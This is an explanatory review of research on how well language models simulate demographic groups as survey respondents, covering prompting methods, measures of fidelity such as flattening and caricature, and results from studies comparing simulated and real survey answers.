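# How faithfully language models impersonate demographic groups, and what that means for research and misuse

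## What it means for a model to speak as a member of a group

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write as almost anyone. A model will usually comply if a user tells it to fill in a questionnaire as a Kenyan teacher or write a post as a rural conservative. Demographic prompting means telling a model to answer or write as a person with stated traits such as race, age, sex, religion or party. A model prompted this way is a simulated respondent when it answers survey or interview questions in place of a person. Market researchers also use the term "synthetic users", and academics use "silicon samples", a term from a 2023 paper by Lisa Argyle and colleagues.

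Simulating survey respondents is attractive because it costs less than fieldwork. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) describes a commercial market where companies promise survey answers within minutes, for a fraction of the price, even for populations that are hard to reach. Researchers disagree about how well the answers match those of real people, partly because they have defined a match in different ways.

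### How a model produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of only four words. After "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the software samples a token, meaning it picks one at random according to these probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Because of sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers, so a researcher can ask one model the same question 500 times and treat the replies as answers from a group of people.

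Temperature is a setting that controls how predictable the choice of token is. The model gives each token a raw score, and the software divides every score by the temperature. Each token's probability is the exponential of its divided score, as a share of the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, so nearly every run gives the same word. At 10 the four words are almost equally likely.

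Raising the temperature can add disagreement to a simulated crowd, but it makes every unlikely token more probable, whether it begins a minority opinion or a garbled sentence. The setting is also becoming harder to use. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* state that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any temperature other than the default. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting whenever a model reasons before it answers, which GPT-6 Astra always does. Researchers who want to vary temperature may have to use a lighter model, or one whose weights anyone can download and run.

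The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its internal numbers so that the word that actually came next becomes more probable. The result is a base model, which has no settled character and continues whatever text it is given, whether that is a forum quarrel or a sermon. Developers then train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and on pairs of responses in which the better one has been marked, usually by people. This produces a post-trained model, such as a chat assistant.

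*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, when a chat model answers as a Black woman, the Assistant is playing a second character. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this double layer may narrow the range of the model's answers, but allows for a simpler explanation, that post-training just makes output less random.

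Their own experiment shows why the kind of model matters. They tested three base models and the post-trained version of each on 59 economic questions from a survey by the American pollster Pew Research Center. In one task, emulation, the model answered in free text as a participant many times, and a second model sorted the replies into Pew's answer categories. In the other, estimation, the model stated what percentage of a group would choose each answer. The base models were better at emulation under every condition, and the post-trained models were generally better at estimation. With the largest pair, about 27 percent of the base model's emulated answers would have had to move to another category to match the real figures, compared with 43 percent of the post-trained model's. In estimation, the post-trained model was off by about 19 percent and the base model by 22.

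The base model's 27 percent is about what it would have scored by giving each of the four answers an equal share. Base models clearly beat equal shares, however, on a second measure, which penalises near misses less than distant ones. More strikingly, the post-trained models could describe a group's opinions tolerably but did a poor job of answering as its members, and raising the temperature to 1.5 did not fix this.

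### Three ways to give a model an identity

Suppose a researcher wants to ask a model, "Should the city raise parking charges to pay for more buses?" The researcher has to put some text before the question to establish who is answering.

The shortest prompts identify the person only by a demographic label before asking a question: "You are a Black woman living in America. Should the city raise parking charges to pay for more buses?" The prompt doesn't specify her age, her income or whether she owns a car, so these depend on whatever the model's training associates with the label.

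A profile lists several traits, as in this prompt: "You are a Black woman aged 46, living in Dayton, Ohio. You have a two-year college degree, earn $52,000 a year and vote Democratic. Should the city raise parking charges to pay for more buses?" Profiles suit survey work because a researcher can fill them in from the columns of an existing dataset, one for each real participant. They vary less than the number of respondents suggests. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026), who works for an AI company, made panels of 500 simulated respondents from four traits each, but each panel had only between 57 and 120 distinct prompts. The prompt also told the model to answer according to what is "typical and plausible" for such a person, which could have narrowed the range of answers, but just as many answer options went unchosen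 by the whole panel when Doudkin removed that phrase.

The third way is to give the model a backstory or an interview, for example: "I grew up in Dayton, where my father repaired church organs. I left college when my son was born and went back at thirty to train as a land surveyor. Most mornings I drive to a new site with the tripod in the back. Should the city raise parking charges to pay for more buses?" Unlike the label and the profile, the story includes a reason to say no, which is that she can't do her job by bus.

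The source of a backstory matters. In one condition of *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), a model expands sex, age, education and income into a description of 120 to 150 words, with a name, hobbies and a life goal. The longer prompt contains no more information about any real person, because the model guesses every added detail from the original four. In *Anamnesis* (2026), a software platform for simulated surveys, a base model first writes a life story in reply to open interview questions. The software then puts demographic questions to a model primed with the story, to find out what sort of person it describes, and selects stories to fit the population under study. Other researchers start from real people. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) compares prompts containing only a person's 34 background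 variables with prompts that also summarize that person's earlier survey answers. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that used full transcripts of two-hour interviews.

Findings about how a model portrays a group depend partly on how the prompt is worded. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed 47 papers and found prompts that address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), prompts that describe someone in the third person, and prompts that reveal the traits through a short question-and-answer exchange. Some state the group, and others imply it with a name such as "Ms. Garcia". In their tests on five models, names and the question-and-answer format produced less stereotyped self-descriptions.

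### What "faithful" can mean

A simulation can match a group's average answer, the spread of answers within the group, the differences between groups, or the answer of one particular person. When it produces free text, it can also match the voice or lead readers to believe the text is genuine. A simulation can easily succeed at one of these and fail at another, as the parking question shows.

Suppose the city polls its residents on a five-point scale, and two simulations are meant to reproduce the result. All the figures are invented. Each row is a response distribution, the percentage of a group that gives each possible answer.

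| | Strongly oppose (1) | Oppose (2) | Neither (3) | Support (4) | Strongly support (5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real poll, Black women | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 3.3 |
| Real poll, other residents | 20 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Bunched simulation, Black women | 0 | 0 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Bunched simulation, other residents | 0 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Copied simulation, Black women | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 3.3 |
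| Copied simulation, other residents | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 3.3 |

The bunched simulation gets both group averages exactly right, and therefore the half-point gap between them. But it contains no Black women who oppose the charge, while 30 percent of the real ones do. This is within-group flattening, meaning that simulated members of a group differ from each other less than real members do. It can be just as extreme in real studies. In the American survey that Doudkin used, 22.1 percent of people reported visiting an emergency room, but two of the five models tested produced no simulated respondents who did.

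The copied simulation reproduces Black women's answers perfectly but gives everybody else the same answers. This is between-group flattening, where simulated groups differ from each other less than the real groups do. A simulation can also make the differences too large. If this one had given the other residents an average of 1.8, the gap between the groups would have been three times its real size. That is one form of caricature, which means exaggerating what distinguishes a group. Grief-Albert and colleagues observed both errors on the same questions. Differences between groups shrank to about 70 percent of their real size in the base models and roughly doubled in the post-trained ones.

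Researchers can separately test how well a simulation predicts individual answers by building each simulated respondent from the traits of one real woman and counting how often the two agree. A simulation that reproduces the exact distribution of Black women's answers but assigns them to individuals at random would match 22 percent of the time (the sum of the squared shares). One in which every woman gives the most common answer, "support", would match 30 percent of the time. Tuning a system only for individual accuracy, when it has little information beyond group membership, will therefore push it towards the most common answer and away from the real distribution.

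Suchecki and Florès used two models to build 14,000 simulated respondents from participants in the European Social Survey. The simulated respondents were more typical than the people they stood for. Their answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for a person's profile, while the real people's answers correlated with it at only 0.44. The simulated answers correlated at 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answers.

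A simulation may match a group's answers to each question separately and still produce people whose answers are inconsistent, such as strong supporters of buses who want all bus lanes removed. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, checked for this by measuring how far each real respondent's answers to 100 questions were from those of the nearest simulated respondent. On two American surveys, all six models left some real respondents without a close counterpart. In the main tests, the models did worse than a program that drew each answer independently from the true percentages, although that program had the advantage of being given those percentages.

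A good match on percentages does not show that a model has simulated anybody. Doudkin also asked models to estimate directly what share of the population would choose each option, without simulating respondents. These estimates were off by an average of 6.3 percentage points, compared with 12.4 for the simulated panels.

Voice covers vocabulary, grammar, tone and what a speaker thinks to bring up, none of which survey percentages test. A simulated land surveyor from Dayton could oppose a parking charge, as the real surveyor would, but sound like a policy memo. She could also mention her race in every sentence, which few people would do when discussing parking. A simulation misportrays a group when it resembles what outsiders say about the group, or say when posing as members, more than what members say themselves.

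Perceived authenticity is how strongly readers believe that a member of the group wrote a text, whether or not it matches how the group speaks. It depends on the reader as much as on the text. A heavy imitation of a dialect may convince someone who has rarely heard it but strike native speakers as mockery. An ordinary post by a real member of the group may look fake to both.

### Who wants simulated people, and what each needs

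Survey researchers have the most demanding requirements. They need the distribution of responses within each group and the differences between groups. If they want to know whether car owners with children answer differently from car owners without, they also need the relations between answers. Success on one of these does not guarantee success on another. Choi and colleagues tested several methods on a South Korean survey about COVID-19 misinformation, which measured people's ability to tell true claims from false. Among the prompting-only methods, the one that best preserved the links between this ability and people's traits was about twice as far off on the ability's distribution as the most accurate prompt.

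Product teams often need only a ranking, such as which of six toothpaste concepts customers prefer. *RADIUS* (2026), a set of measures for simulated surveys, finds that the ranking of answers is generally easier to reproduce than the distribution. Suchecki and Florès describe a method developed with Colgate-Palmolive that recovered the ranking of purchase intent across 57 product surveys at about 90 percent of the reliability people show when asked twice. But a team looking for the one customer in twenty who will hate the product needs the full distribution, and a simulation whose answers cluster too closely will miss that customer.

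Annotation is the labelling of data, for example marking which comments are offensive. People of different backgrounds may reasonably disagree about the labels. Researchers specify an identity only to capture these differences, so simulated groups that label everything alike add nothing. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) came close to observing this problem on tasks of this sort in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*.

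Game and story writers need a voice, usually for one character at a time, and have little use for percentages. The character may be better for being unlike most of the group. Variation within the group matters when the same model has to voice every character in a village.

Influence operators, who post as members of a group to sway opinion, only need their posts to seem authentic. An operator can also generate twenty posts as a Dayton surveyor and publish only the one that sounds right. A pollster who picked simulated respondents that way would be making up the result.

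## Survey comparisons: averages, spread and the effect of naming a group

Most of the evidence on simulated respondents comes from one experimental design. A researcher takes a survey that real people have already answered, turns each participant's recorded traits into a prompt, and gives the model that prompt with a question from the survey. The researcher then compares the model's answers with the participants' answers, both for the whole sample and for each group.

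Researchers can collect a model's answers in two ways. They can sample a reply and record the option it names, or they can label the options A to E in the prompt, read the probability the model assigns to each letter as its next token, and rescale these probabilities to add up to 100 percent. The second method gives a full response distribution from a single query, but it requires access to the probabilities, which not every commercial interface provides.

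### GPT-3 as an American voter

In *Out of One, Many* (2022; journal version 2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced the term "silicon samples". They used GPT-3, a base model OpenAI released in 2020, and the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of voters. For each survey participant, they wrote a short first-person description covering up to ten traits, including race, age, church attendance, ideology and party. They then measured how likely GPT-3 was to complete "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate's name.

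GPT-3's estimate of Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote in 2016 was 43.2 percent, compared with 47.7 percent among the participants. For 2020, which came after its training text ended, the estimate was 47.2 percent, compared with 41.2 percent among the participants. When each simulated person was counted as voting for the likelier candidate, the simulated and real votes matched for 85 percent of participants in 2012, 87 percent in 2016 and 89 percent in 2020.

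These figures depend heavily on the profiles, which include party and ideology, and those two facts are usually enough to guess how an American voted. Agreement reached 97 percent for strong partisans. For independents who leaned to neither party, it was 59, 62 and 53 percent in the three elections, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find these voters hard to predict.

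They called the property they were testing algorithmic fidelity, which is the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human groups. They proposed four criteria for it:

1. Readers cannot tell the generated answers from human ones.
2. Readers can infer the person's traits from the answers.
3. The answers follow naturally from the profile in form, tone and content.
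4. The relationships between traits, opinions and behaviour match those in human data.

For its first two tests, "Out of One, Many" compared GPT-3's four-word descriptions of Democrats and Republicans with descriptions that people had written for an earlier survey. Readers thought a person had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1 percent of the human lists and 52.8 percent of GPT-3's, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. For the fourth test, GPT-3 was given a person's real answers to eleven questions and had to predict the twelfth. The associations between items were close to the human ones on average, but eleven real answers give the model much more information than a demographic label does.

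Argyle and colleagues set no pass mark for any criterion. Nor does any of the four test directly for within-group flattening.

### Default opinions and the effect of steering

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared whole response distributions. Its dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 Pew questions with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. The study tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs.

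Their score is based on the smallest total distance that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If *W* is the average distance per person, in steps, and *N* is the number of options, the score is 1 − *W*/(*N* − 1), so 1 means a perfect match. In the invented parking poll above, the bunched simulation of Black women is 0.8 steps away from the real Black women, so it scores 1 − 0.8/4, or 0.80. The real "other residents" score 0.875 against the real Black women, so their answers are a closer match than the simulation's.

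When given no demographic profile, every model was less representative of the American public than any of the 60 groups. Base models came closest to the views of people with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to the views of liberal, educated and well-off people. One of them, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer, and gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. Its answers reflected the most common view among liberals and moderates and left out the views of people in those groups who disagreed.

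Santurkar and colleagues then steered the models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They tried three ways of stating the group and kept whichever worked best on each question, which favours the models. Most models moved closer to the named group. But the gains were modest and similar for most groups, so the models still represented some groups better than others.

Asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country can push its answers past what people there actually think. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) put 2,556 questions from two international surveys to a chat model made by Anthropic. By default, its answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking how someone from Russia would respond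 brought the answers closer to Russian opinion overall. But when asked about sex between unmarried adults, the model playing a Russian chose "morally unacceptable" 73.9 percent of the time, compared with about 31 percent of real Russians. Translating the questions into Russian, without naming the country, left the answers closer to American opinion than to Russian.

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested two open-weight models on 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries. Adding the country to the profile raised the correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Adding more detail to the profile brought no consistent further improvement. An average of survey results from the surrounding region predicted a country's answers better than either model did.

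### Averages that match and relationships that don't

In 2023 political scientists again used the ANES, this time to test ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo on feeling thermometers, a more detailed measure than vote choice. A feeling thermometer asks people to rate a group, such as Muslims or Republicans, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The researchers built profiles from 7,530 participants, including their party and ideology, and generated 30 sets of ratings for each.

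Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the real one, though that is a generous margin, and the order of the groups from coldest to warmest was largely right. But the spread was too narrow, so a researcher who used simulated data to plan a real survey could interview too few people. Based on the ChatGPT data, interviewing 33 partisans would give a 99 percent chance of detecting a rise in hostility between the parties since 2012. Based on the real data, it would take almost ten times as many.

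The simulation reproduced the relationships between traits and ratings even less accurately. Social scientists often use regression to estimate how much an answer changes with one trait, such as age, when the other traits stay the same. Here, 48 percent of the simulated estimates differed significantly from the real ones, and about a third of those had the wrong sign. A researcher using an estimate with the wrong sign would report, for example, that a rating rises with age when it really falls.

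The same prompt also gave noticeably different answers in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI had updated the model, so a result from a commercial model may be impossible to reproduce a few months later.

### Do the letters decide the answers?

A more basic objection is that a model may respond to a question's layout and hardly at all to its content. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models, without giving them profiles. All the models were substantially biased in how often they chose the option labelled "A". GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, would appear to represent a population with far too many or far too few women, depending on the order of the options for sex.

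The researchers then averaged each model's answers over many orderings of the answer options. Base models gave nearly equal shares to every option, whatever the question. Post-trained models varied more, but even GPT-4, which came closest to the census, was nearer to equal shares than to the census on 19 of the 25 questions.

This undermines claims about whom a model represents. A program that picked parking answers at random would score 0.95 against the other residents in the invented poll and 0.925 against Black women. It would seem to represent the other residents better only because their answers are more evenly spread. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in OpinionQA. Base models seemed to best represent low-income, moderate, Protestant and Catholic respondents, whose answers are closest to an even split. The models seemed to represent people over 65 and widowed people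 badly, and these groups' answers are furthest from an even split.

Santurkar and colleagues had shuffled the answer options as a check, and their findings held. Shuffling addresses a model's preference for particular option letters, but not a tendency to spread its answers evenly across the options, which would persist in any order.

Results from newer models are somewhat more reassuring. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open-weight models rate texts on a five-point scale. The probabilities the models gave to the five answer letters correlated at 0.83 with the shares of human raters who chose them. But the letters were always in the same order, and A was the most common human answer, so the correlation could hide some bias towards A. A second measure gives their findings stronger support. It checks only whether the model's most likely answer is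 also the group's most common one, so a model cannot improve its score by spreading its answers evenly, and their main conclusions held under it.

Researchers can also avoid lettered answer options. In the tests of products like toothpaste that Suchecki and Florès describe, the model answers in its own words, and software places the answer on the scale by measuring its similarity to a set of reference statements. This kept both the response distributions and the rankings realistic. To test whether a group label helps, researchers can ask the same question with and without the label, keeping the answer options in the same order. A fixed preference for one letter cannot then by itself explain a difference between the two results.

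### Whether a label moves answers towards the group

Naming a person's group can help a model predict their answer only as far as the trait itself predicts it. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how well traits predict answers in ten datasets where people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. The recorded information about the raters, mostly demographics and sometimes attitudes, never explained more than 10.6 percent of the variation in their ratings. For the 2012 presidential vote in the ANES, traits and attitudes together explained 72 percent. This difference explains much of GPT-3's success with votes.

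On ANES questions, one of the best models that Hu and Collier tested captured 81 percent of the variation that a simple regression trained on the real answers could explain. When people's traits explained less than a tenth of the variation, as is usual for text ratings, even the best models made poor use of them. This limits how well models predict individual ratings, but a model could get those wrong and still match the group's distribution.

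Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023) looked at group averages in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, which had nine models rate Reddit comments for offensiveness and emails for politeness. When the prompt named no group, the models' ratings were closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators. Naming the group did not reliably close the gap. For example, it helped GPT-3.5 predict how offensive Black and Asian annotators would find a comment, but made both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse at predicting Black annotators' politeness ratings.

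Occhipinti and colleagues tested how naming a group affects the match between whole distributions of answers, using the score from OpinionQA. It improved the match for 10 of 11 base models. Among the 12 post-trained models, it improved the match for five, left two unchanged and worsened it for five. The average change for post-trained models was near zero, but the effect differed by group. Their match with White annotators and with men improved slightly, while their match with Black annotators got worse, especially on offensiveness, where the score fell by 0.074. On a five-point scale, that is like moving every answer another 0.3 of a step away from the people the model is supposed to represent. The combined label "Black woman" caused the largest drop, 0.087.

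The table shows what went wrong by comparing each group's real difference from the average offensiveness rating with how much naming the group changed post-trained models' ratings. Both are percentages of the scale's length.

| Group named | Real difference from average | Change in the models' rating |
|---|---|---|
| White | −1.8 | −2.6 |
| Black | +5.2 | +8.0 |
| Asian | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| Man | +0.6 | −0.4 |
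| Woman | +0.3 | +3.9 |

Black annotators find the comments more offensive than average, but the models overstated the difference by half. Women barely differ from the average, so most of the difference the models showed for them was false. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret these errors as a stereotype about who takes offence. The more a group label raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the less closely those ratings matched the group's own.

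The models rated emails as much less polite than people did, so a label that pushed ratings up usually improved the score. The Asian label pushed them up too, although real Asian annotators rate emails as slightly less polite than average. A label can therefore improve the score by offsetting a general error, without making the model reflect the group's views any better.

### Tests on models from 2026

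Most of the models described so far are obsolete, and the open-weight ones that Occhipinti and colleagues used are much smaller than today's leading systems. However, newer models' answers still vary too little. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three recent models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American respondents. GPT-6.1 Sol, which they queried in October 2026, had the narrowest spread of the three. On questions about topics such as climate policy and taxes, its standard deviation within each party was 41 percent of the human figure, and its gap between the parties was 2.2 times the human gap. The two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, had standard deviations between 56 and 91 percent of the human figure across three surveys.

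The set-up may explain part of GPT-6.1 Sol's narrow spread. The model answered all of a person's questions in one go, which could make its answers follow a party line more closely, and it ran at a low reasoning setting. But the narrowness fits other recent work. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares simulated samples with the World Values Survey and finds less spread on every question, with only about 24 percent of the human variance. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so GPT-6.1 Sol's standard deviation figure within parties corresponds to about 17 percent of the human variance.

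*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found that two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same pair of answers to two questions 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for real people matched on those traits. The paper also compared differences between groups. When the real survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, the simulation got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51, with 10 ties.

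Claude did far better on the direction of group differences in a test that did not ask it to play anyone. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the national result for a survey question and asked for the percentages in a group within that country, such as an age band. The models repeated the national figure exactly for 14 to 20 percent of the 382 real group differences too large to be sampling noise. When they gave a different figure, it was in the right direction 87 to 88 percent of the time. Counting each repeated national figure as half right, they scored 79 to 83 percent.

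Imam's company sells a rival model, so it had little incentive to overstate Claude's performance. The task was much easier than simulating a respondent, because Claude started from the correct national figure and only had to adjust it. Grief-Albert and colleagues had likewise found post-trained models better at estimating a group's opinions than at answering as its members. A good part of Claude's score required no language model. A simple statistical formula got 77 percent of the directions right by adding a group's usual difference from the national figure on earlier questions.

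## Survey comparisons: individual answers and differences between groups

Some studies, such as the 2023 test of ChatGPT on feeling thermometers, conclude that language models flatten groups. Others conclude that models caricature them, as in the economic survey where post-trained models roughly doubled the real differences between groups. A single model can do both, as Bang and colleagues found with GPT-6.1 Sol, because the spread within groups and the distance between groups are separate quantities. Much of the apparent conflict comes from measures that combine the two.

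### How flattening can look like caricature

One such measure is η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups. Researchers calculate it by dividing the variance of the group averages by the total variance, which is that same variance plus the typical variance within a group. It is 0 when every group has the same average and 1 when a person's group fully determines their answer, with everyone in a group answering alike.

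Suppose two groups of equal size average 2.8 and 3.2 on a rating scale, with a variance of 1 within each group. The overall average is 3.0 and each group is 0.2 away from it, so the variance between groups is 0.2², or 0.04. Group membership explains 0.04/1.04, or about 4 percent, of the total variance (η²). If a simulation reproduces both averages exactly but has a variance of only 0.04 within each group, η² rises thirteenfold to 0.04/0.08, or 50 percent, even though the difference between the group averages is the same.

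This example works only on a scale with fine gradations, such as a slider. If people can choose only whole numbers, a group that averages 2.8 has the least variance, 0.16, when 80 percent choose 3 and 20 percent choose 2. η² then cannot exceed 20 percent unless the group averages change.

Bang and colleagues reported the gap between parties and the spread within them separately. Across seven combinations of model and survey, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones. The gap between the parties was at least about 40 percent too wide in all seven. GPT-6.1 Sol's gap was 2.2 times the human one. Because η² depends on squares, this multiplied the ratio of between-party to within-party variance by about 5. The model's narrower spread multiplied the ratio by about 6, so the two errors contributed almost equally. For the smaller model Qwen3.8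 on the same survey, the gap multiplied the ratio by 3.4 and the spread by 1.2, so most of the distortion came from the gap. Sampling noise cannot account for the wider gaps, because two separate samples of real people differed in their party gap by less than 10 percent.

### Language models against a lookup table

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, argue that the main problem is caricature. They took ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey, with participants in 63 countries. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Meta's open-weight Llama, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model received a real participant's traits. The American profiles included party and political views, while the international ones had only country, age group, sex, education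 and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. The models gave a single answer in one version of the task and a probability for every option in the other.

Chen and colleagues compared the models with simple predictors that use no language model. They fitted these to half of the real participants and scored them on people from the other half. The main predictor is a lookup table, which finds real people with the same traits and returns their most common answer. Another is logistic regression, which estimates how each trait changes the probability of each answer.

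On the American questions, the best language model predicted 58.9 percent of individual answers correctly. The lookup table also got 58.9 percent, and logistic regression got 62.2 percent. On the world values questions, every model scored 11 to 22 percentage points below the lookup table, which got about 39 percent right.

A simulated crowd with a perfect response distribution could still lose to this lookup table, as in the parking poll, so losing to it does not by itself make a simulation unfaithful. Many of the world values questions also have ten-point scales, on which requiring an exact match is a harsh test. On these questions, Sonnet 4.6 was off by an average of 1.84 scale points and the lookup table by 1.74.

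A fairer test measures how much probability a model gave to the answer the person actually chose. The models did worse than a table of similar people's answers on this test too, although all except the smallest Llama came close. But the table requires thousands of real answers to the same question, which a researcher with a new question does not have.

The models did much better on the overall response distribution, particularly when they stated probabilities. Chen and colleagues measured the mismatch with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. On the American survey, the divergence was 0.011 to 0.023 when the models stated probabilities and 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers. A company that checked only this figure might trust the simulation for tasks it cannot do.

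### How much of the caricature is real

To measure stereotyping, Chen and colleagues subtracted the real η² from the simulated one. The median difference was positive for every model on both surveys, generally between 3 and 14 percentage points. Some questions showed far larger differences. Political views explained about 10 percent of the real variation in attitudes to men's and women's roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the simulated variation. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5 percent and up to 67 percent.

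Reduced variation within groups could alone produce the typical result. Suppose a trait explains 2 percent of the variation in real answers and 10 percent in simulated ones, and the group averages are the same in both. The standard deviation within simulated groups would then be 43 percent of its real size, close to the 41 percent Bang and colleagues measured for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Lower variance within groups could not by itself produce the result for banks. The variance would have to fall to less than a hundredth of the human figure. The question has three answer options, so this could happen only if nearly everyone in a group chose the same one. Two such groups would have averages either almost identical or at least a full step apart, but the real averages differ by a small amount. The simulated averages must therefore be further apart than the real ones.

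Small samples also inflate η². Even when answers are unrelated to group membership, its expected value is (*g* − 1)/(*n* − 1), where *g* is the number of groups and *n* the number of respondents. Chen and colleagues used about 100 simulated respondents per question but took the human figures from the full surveys. With seven political categories, chance would add about 6 percentage points to the simulated η², far too little to explain the result for banks.

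Comparisons between countries are much more vulnerable to this problem. If about 90 simulated people were spread over all 63 countries, chance alone would give an η² of about 0.69. The study calculated margins of error by resampling the same respondents, which does not remove the bias. Its evidence that models exaggerate the effect of country is therefore weak.

Chen and colleagues also worked out how the errors would affect a company or public body choosing which segment to target. For each question and trait, they calculated the share of each segment that answered at the high end of the scale, then measured the gap between the highest and lowest shares. With Sonnet 4.6 giving single answers, the median gap was 2.3 times the real one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the world survey. The segment with the highest simulated share was wrong in 50 percent of American cases and 72 percent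 of world cases.

Some of the simulated divisions barely existed among real people. In 28 percent of world cases for Sonnet 4.6, and up to 41 percent for other models, simulated segments differed by at least 25 percentage points where real ones differed by 10 or less. For example, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether government or individuals should be responsible for people's needs, while simulated people differed by 74.

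These gaps can grow without any movement in the averages. The bunched simulation in the invented parking poll has the right average for both groups. If the groups are equal in size, the measures come out like this:

| Measure | Real poll | Bunched simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between group averages | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variation explained by group (η²) | 4% | 25% |
| Cramér's V | 0.20 | 0.50 |
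| Gap in share who support or strongly support | 15 points | 30 points |

Cramér's V measures the association between group and answer from 0 to 1, ignoring the order of the options. Chen and colleagues used it to check that their result did not depend on treating answers as numbers. The result held, but reduced variation within groups also raises Cramér's V.

The effect on the gap in shares depends on which answers the researcher counts. If only "strongly support" counts, the real gap is 10 points and the simulated one is zero, because no simulated respondent chooses that option. Flattening should therefore make some gaps too large and others too small, but nearly all of Sonnet 4.6's were too large. This suggests that the model does exaggerate differences between groups, although small samples also widen the gaps. If half of a population holds some opinion and a researcher randomly draws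 seven groups of 14 people from it, the highest and lowest shares will differ by about 35 points on average.

Small samples can also make the wrong segment rank highest. The wrong-segment rates and the two-fold to four-fold gaps are therefore hard to interpret without equally small samples of real people for comparison. The 74-point education gap is better supported, since its margin of error runs from 60 to 86 points and flattening alone could produce it only if the groups were implausibly uniform.

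### Direction, size and party

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with limited samples of real people. The researchers built simulated respondents from 1,271 participants in a 2025 survey of Baltimore and the neighbouring county. GPT-4.1 then generated these respondents' answers to 22 questions that the survey would add in 2026. The researchers registered the predictions before collecting any real answers, so the model could not have memorised the results.

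For each question, the researchers calculated the difference between two groups, such as city and county residents. They then ranked the questions from the largest difference in one direction to the largest in the other, and compared the simulated and real rankings. To see how good a prediction could be, they split the real participants into random halves and compared the halves with each other.

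| Groups compared | Correlation between model and half of real sample | Correlation between two halves of real sample | Questions with the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and county residents | 0.82 | 0.88 | 86% |
| Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 | 86% |
| Full-time employed and unemployed | 0.51 | 0.55 | 71% |
| Conservatives and liberals | 0.03 | 0.35 | 52% |

For place and employment, the model predicted almost as well as half of the real sample did. Conservatives and liberals differed so little on these mostly local matters that there was little to predict.

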